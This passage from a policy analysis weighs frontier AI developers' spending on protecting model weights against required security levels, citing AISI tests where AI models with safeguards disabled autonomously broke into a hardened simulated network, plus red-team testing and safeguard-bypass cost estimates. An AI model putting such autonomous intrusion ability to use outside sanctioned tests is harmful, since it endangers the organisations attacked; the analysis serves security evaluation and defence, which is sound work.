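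These problems leave analysts without the data to relate spending to protection. A bank can compare its fraud losses with its security budget every year and see roughly what the last $10 million achieved. An AI developer that doubles its budget, and knows of no thefts in the year before or the year after, learns very little about what the extra money achieved.

### A required level that keeps moving

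The cost side of the gap changes as attacks become cheaper, and some measurements of how quickly this is happening now exist. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from its hardest network so far, which has stronger controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, gives GPT-6.2's record as 12 successes in 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, a twentieth of the budget RAND allows its weakest class of attacker.

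AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. A simulated network also has no employees to bribe or suppliers to compromise, and a frontier developer may be better defended. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

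AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a longer trend for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time human experts would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than a threefold increase in a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

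AISI treats these figures as rough. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models complete almost all of them, so the test can no longer measure those models well. The tasks are also separate exercises rather than attacks on defended companies. The trend therefore shows that the attacker's tools are improving quickly, but it can't be converted into a new security level.

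Safeguards on the leading models delay the spread of this ability, but probably not for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models anyone can download perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current lag holds, a downloadable model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra will follow within about seven months of Astra's release, and its users will be able to remove any safeguards.

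Small changes in an attacker's costs can greatly change the protection a developer needs. In the earlier example of a $10 billion model, a $1 billion operation and an attacker with no fear of a response, the developer had to keep the attack's chance of success below 10 per cent. If AI cuts the operation's cost to $100 million, the chance has to stay below 1 per cent. If the model's value also doubles, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent. In practice the cost may fall by less, because AI reduces the cost of hacking more than the cost of recruiting a researcher or breaking into a building.

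*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a more formal model, in which the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how much effort to make. In one set of simulations, the defender could deter the attacker once the attacker's cost of effort reached 0.6 in the model's units. Letting the defender also invest in faster recovery made deterrence cheaper but did not change the threshold. The spending needed for the same degree of deterrence can therefore vary even when the attacker stays the same.

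New discoveries can also bring costs forward. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026), the two companies said in early December 2026 that they would move an overhaul of their encryption to 2027 from "several years out". An analyst who had calculated either company's 2027 spending gap in November would have had to revise it within weeks, although the company's existing defences had not changed.

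### Below SL5 is not the same as spending too little

Commentators often treat three claims as one: that developers' protection is below SL5, that they spend less than SL5 costs, and that they spend too little.

Several sources provide strong evidence of a shortfall in protection. The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic point to one, as do Anthropic's admissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at SL3.

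Inadequate security doesn't prove that a developer is spending too little. The *International AI Safety Report* says that closing the gaps needs substantial investment, but also that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. A company at SL3 could therefore be spending at the full rate that SL5 requires and still be years from reaching it.

Nor does spending less than SL5 costs mean spending too little. Almost every company in the world spends less than that, and most are right to. To show that a developer should spend more, a critic has to show that the extra protection is worth its price. If an upgrade costs ΔC a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by Δp, it is worth buying when the harm from a theft, H, is large enough:

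**H > ΔC ÷ Δp**

Suppose Company C's upgrade to SL5 would lower the yearly chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. The upgrade is then worth buying at the low price if a theft would do more than $5 billion of harm, and at the high price if it would do more than $34 billion.

The answer then depends on whose harm counts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes several victims of a weight theft. The developer's business suffers, its country may lose years of technological advantage, and the public faces a model that the thief has stripped of safeguards. Nevo adds that if a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, the developer may lose nothing for years.

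If a theft would cost Company C $4 billion and everyone else $40 billion, the upgrade would lose money for its shareholders but benefit society overall, at either the low or the high price. Someone who says the company spends too little is therefore assuming that it ought to pay to prevent harm to others. That is a reasonable principle, and many countries apply it to pollution. But a person could accept all these numbers and still argue that protecting a country from foreign states is the government's job. On that view, too little is spent on protecting the models, but the developer is not necessarily the one who should pay.

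Faisal relays Neuberger's complaint that OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending doesn't match their warnings. This complaint avoids some of this difficulty, because if a company tells the public that its models could help cause a catastrophe, a critic can use the company's own estimate of the harm. But the critic still needs to know what the company spends and how much a larger budget would reduce the risk.

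### When SL3 may be enough

There is a good case for leaving some models at SL3. A thief gains little from stealing a model whose abilities are already available for free, and AISI's results suggest that free models match the best models' hacking abilities within months. A developer that spent three years building an SL5 site for today's best model would finish long after most of the model's secrets had lost their value. In the meantime, SL3 would keep criminal groups out, if the developer achieved it.

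Stricter security also has downsides for the public. Much safety research requires many people to experiment with the newest models, and isolating those models would slow that work. For a model with modest capabilities, the harm from slower safety research could exceed the harm from a theft.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a compromise called "differential security". A developer would list all the models it uses internally and give stronger protection to those that pose more risk than its best public model. Examples include models without safeguards, models with extra training in hacking, and models that researchers have deliberately taught to misbehave. These riskier models would need defences that can at least stop OC4 attackers. Other models could stay at the company's ordinary level of security.

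The proposal works less well when public and restricted products share the same weights, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do, because both then need the stronger protection. Companies also cannot always predict which model will be dangerous, and SL5 takes too long to build for them to wait until they know.

Differential security would also change how an analyst reports the gap. A developer might protect 20 models at SL3 when 17 need SL3, two need SL4 and one needs SL5. The average gap would be 0.2 levels, but a state would target the model with a gap of two. A list of gaps by model would be much more useful than an average or a single figure for the company.

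### Measuring protection directly

An analyst who wants to know how safe the weights are can avoid many of these problems by measuring outcomes instead of dollars. The result of a test attack reflects the protection provided by a cloud provider's guards, regardless of who pays them. It also reflects any unmonitored entry points, even if the company spent heavily on securing the main one.

Nevo's proposed quarterly attacks by US intelligence and military teams would be the most realistic test, but they would give only a few results. If a developer repelled all four attacks in a year, an attack's chance of success could still be as high as 53 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/4)). Showing that the chance was below 10 per cent would take 29 failed attacks in a row, or more than seven years of quarterly tests, and the calculation assumes that neither side changes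 in that time. Testers would learn more by recording how far each attack got, how long it took and when the company noticed.

AI agents could run far more tests. The fastest attack on AISI's network cost $50, and at that price 1,000 runs would cost $50,000. These runs would test software and network defences thoroughly but would show little about defences against bribery, break-ins or tampering with equipment.

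Another possibility is to report what a successful attack costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker has to spend to get past each model's safeguards against misuse, and gives only a minimum where nobody defeated them completely. A similar figure for stealing weights would be in dollars, like a budget, but would describe what the defence achieves. Readers could compare it with RAND's attacker classes. If testers stole a company's weights for $200,000, for example, the company would struggle to claim SL3, since OC3 attackers have up to $1 million.

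How long an intruder goes unnoticed also matters. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* gives a case in which two defences had the same 58 per cent chance of compromise, but the expected time under the attacker's control was more than twice as long with one of them. If a company limits how fast data can leave, a difference like that could determine whether a thief gets the whole model or a useless fragment.

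| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test attacks by state-grade teams | Whether skilled people can reach the weights by any route | Too few tests for a precise success rate |
| Test attacks by AI agents | How well software and networks hold up over many runs | Little information about people, buildings and suppliers |
| Cost of the cheapest successful test | A price to compare with attackers' budgets | Real attackers may know a cheaper way |
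| Time to notice a simulated theft | Whether the company could interrupt a real one | Staff may be more alert if they expect a test |
| Audited security level | Whether the company has installed the required measures | The measures may not stop a real attacker |

An audit covers things that a test attack can easily miss, such as how many employees can copy the weights. But the auditor needs inside access and a suitable standard. A company might also need a new audit each time AI gets much better at hacking, not just once a year.

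Audits and test attacks are more informative together, because each can expose errors in the other. Suppose an auditor rates a developer at SL4, and a team working within an OC4 budget then steals the weights on its first two attempts. A defence that stops four such attacks in five would let both through only 4 per cent of the time, so the auditor's rating is probably wrong.
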